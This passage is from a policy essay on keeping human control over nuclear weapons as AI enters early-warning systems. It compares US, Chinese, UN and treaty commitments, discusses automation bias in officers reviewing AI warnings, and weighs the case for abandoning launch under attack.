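Narrower limits seem more practical. Engineers could show from ordinary recordings that a filter accepts fewer than one false track in 1,000, or that a message checker catches 99.9% of deliberately corrupted messages. An inspector could verify these figures, although they would not give a probability of nuclear war. An overall limit might still be worth setting because officials would have to write down their assumptions, and outsiders with access could challenge them.

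### What governments have promised

Most public commitments concern human control. They differ in whether they protect only the launch decision or also the information that leads to it.

| Commitment | Launch decision | Information behind it |
|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | Covered | Covered, for "critical" actions |
| Biden-Xi statement, 2024 | Covered | Not covered |
| Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 | Covers carrying out the president's decision | Not clearly covered |
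| Strategic Command, 2025 | Covered | Covered, for "critical" actions |
| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | Covered | Probably covered, but early warning is not named |
| Declaration by parties to the nuclear ban treaty, 2026 | Covered | Covered, with early warning named |

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that their countries would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". A president could keep this promise and still order a launch because an AI had wrongly confirmed an attack. Chatham House suggests extending the promise to all nuclear-armed states, which would be worthwhile, but the wording would still allow leaders to base a launch decision on an AI's error.

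The United States, Britain and France had already gone further in a 2022 UN working paper, promising to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons. According to Shanahan, the paper did not mention AI. The US State Department put the same language into a draft declaration on military AI, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

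In a March 2025 statement quoted by Hays, Strategic Command uses similar words, promising to keep a person involved in every action "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. "Informing" should include missile warning, but the statement does not define "critical". If a filter removed 80% of the Space Force's 6,500 monthly missile events before any operator saw them, about 5,200 decisions a month would have no human in the loop. Strategic Command could call each one routine rather than critical, even though one wrongly removed track might be the first sign of an attack.

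The U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, is the only one of these commitments written into national law. In a "sense of Congress", which expresses an opinion, Congress welcomes AI as an opportunity to strengthen early-warning networks and asks for particular care. In a statement of policy, Congress then says that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards and lists three ways it might do so.

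- "The functionality of weapons systems" seems to concern the weapons themselves. Hays notes that the Air Force has designated NC3 as a weapons system, so a lawyer might argue that warning software is included, but the section does not say so.
- "The validation of communications from command authorities" sounds like checking a missile warning. It actually refers to messages that come from commanders, such as launch orders, while warnings travel up to them.
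- "Positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" means that people must act to carry out an order. It applies after the president has decided.

The policy statement therefore places no clear condition on the information a president receives. It also uses "should" rather than "shall" and names no agency to enforce it. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, published by Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, describes it as allowing AI in early warning while keeping final authorisation under human control. This is a fair account of the section's purpose and confirms that Congress was not trying to keep AI out of early warning.

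### UN and treaty texts

The broadest official text is the UN General Assembly's resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). Mexico proposed it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The Assembly demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those with AI, and urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies stating that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

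Oversight of whole systems covers more than the final decision, and the resolution's preamble mentions misleading outputs and shorter response times. But the resolution never names early warning, so a state could claim that its satellites and radars are separate from those systems. It also describes automation bias as affecting training data and the design of algorithms. That sentence omits the more familiar problem of an officer trusting the output too much.

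The UN General Assembly's disarmament committee approved the nuclear resolution in November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. On the same day it approved a more general resolution on military AI by 166 to 5, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full Assembly adopted the nuclear resolution in December by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The UN record lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among those against. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, notes that no nuclear-weapon state supported the resolution, so China must have abstained.

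The votes against the resolution show that these governments would rather make their own promises than accept the Assembly's, not that they want machines to control nuclear weapons. France and Britain voted against it even though it cites their joint promise on "informing and executing" decisions. General Assembly resolutions are not legally binding.

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty met from 27 April to 22 May 2026 to review the treaty but did not agree on a substantive final document (春夏冬, 2026, *日本の核廃絶決議案、国連第一委で150か国の賛成で採択 中ロなど7か国が反対*). In October, a Japanese resolution on nuclear disarmament passed the UN disarmament committee by 150 to 7, with 25 abstentions. China and Russia voted against it. The resolution's examples of ways to reduce nuclear risk include talks on the dangers and benefits of new technology, and advance notice of ballistic missile and space launches.

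Launch notices may improve warning more than another promise of human control would, provided that they reach the radar crews. Norway's notice apparently did not reach Russian radar crews in 1995.

On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. Their declaration explicitly warns about AI in "early warning systems", according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press story. The declaration is the clearest of these texts on this point, but all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

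### Whether a human in the loop is enough

The argument for relying on a human in the loop is fairly strong. A machine can't start a nuclear war by itself if a person must act first. People can also draw on knowledge that the program lacks, as staff did during the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983. This rule is simple enough for rivals to agree on, and a government can adopt it without revealing how its warning software works.

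Critics accept the rule but think it solves only part of the problem. Shaw and colleagues report a concern among their organisation's advisers that it may be "necessary but insufficient", because AI can make the information people use less reliable. Shanahan says the attention to launch pledges overshadows this problem. Williams asks what meaningful control would be if leaders depended on AI assessments, or if AI had shortened the time for decisions so much that they needed AI to keep up. The Federation of American Scientists warns that a person formally making the decision may end up just watching the machine make it.

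The critics have the stronger argument about false warnings. Keeping a person in the loop almost completely prevents a machine from launching without authorisation, but that person can stop a false confirmation only by noticing that it is false. In the mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists were right in 45.5% of cases when the supposed AI was wrong. If warning officers did equally well, they would miss more than half of the AI's errors. An independent second sensor could stop a far larger share.

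A more strongly worded commitment would help a little. A government could promise not to tell its leader that a warning is confirmed unless a person has checked it against data that the AI did not process. The government's own auditors could verify that it kept this promise, though other countries could not easily do so.

### Gaining time by waiting

Keeping the option to launch under attack leaves too little time for many of these safeguards. A president willing to wait until warheads were due to arrive, about 30 minutes after an intercontinental launch, would have much better evidence than any AI could offer, because it would be clear whether nuclear explosions had occurred. Higgins wants AI to create time for decisions instead of speeding them up, but a change in launch policy could create more time than any program, because the missiles' flight time would no longer set the deadline.

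William Perry, a former US defence secretary, argued in 2016 for scrapping land-based missiles, largely because a president might launch them on a false alarm. In 2013, the Obama administration told the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of launch under attack in its plans, because it considered a surprise disarming attack very unlikely, but it kept the option of launching under attack.

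Opponents argue that the option to launch helps to deter an attack. If an enemy knew that American missiles would stay in their silos, it might hope to destroy them before they could be used, or to kill the president or cut communications before anyone gave an order. In its 2018 nuclear policy review, the Trump administration argued that taking ICBMs off alert would leave them vulnerable to a first strike and that the United States would have to rush to make them ready again in a crisis.

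Arithmetic weakens the first part of this objection. The United States has about 400 ICBMs, which have carried one warhead each in recent years. An attacker that aimed two warheads at every silo would use 800 warheads to destroy 400, and would still face the submarines at sea. The danger to the president and communications is harder to dismiss. A delayed order like the one in the "decide under attack" proposal, published by the Carnegie Endowment, would partly address this danger, provided commanders could cancel the order if no warheads arrived.

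The case for waiting depends heavily on the submarines. Shanahan warns that AI able to locate them reliably could make a country doubt its ability to retaliate, and so increase the incentive to strike first. No one is publicly known to be able to do this yet. If it became possible, a president would have less reason to feel safe waiting, however good the warning system was.

Other countries would also have to choose to wait. An American president's decision to wait would not stop a Russian leader from launching on a false alarm, and the Pentagon says China is developing the ability to launch on warning too. Waiting would not protect against a false intelligence report of a coming attack either, since a leader who believed it might strike before any missile was in the air.
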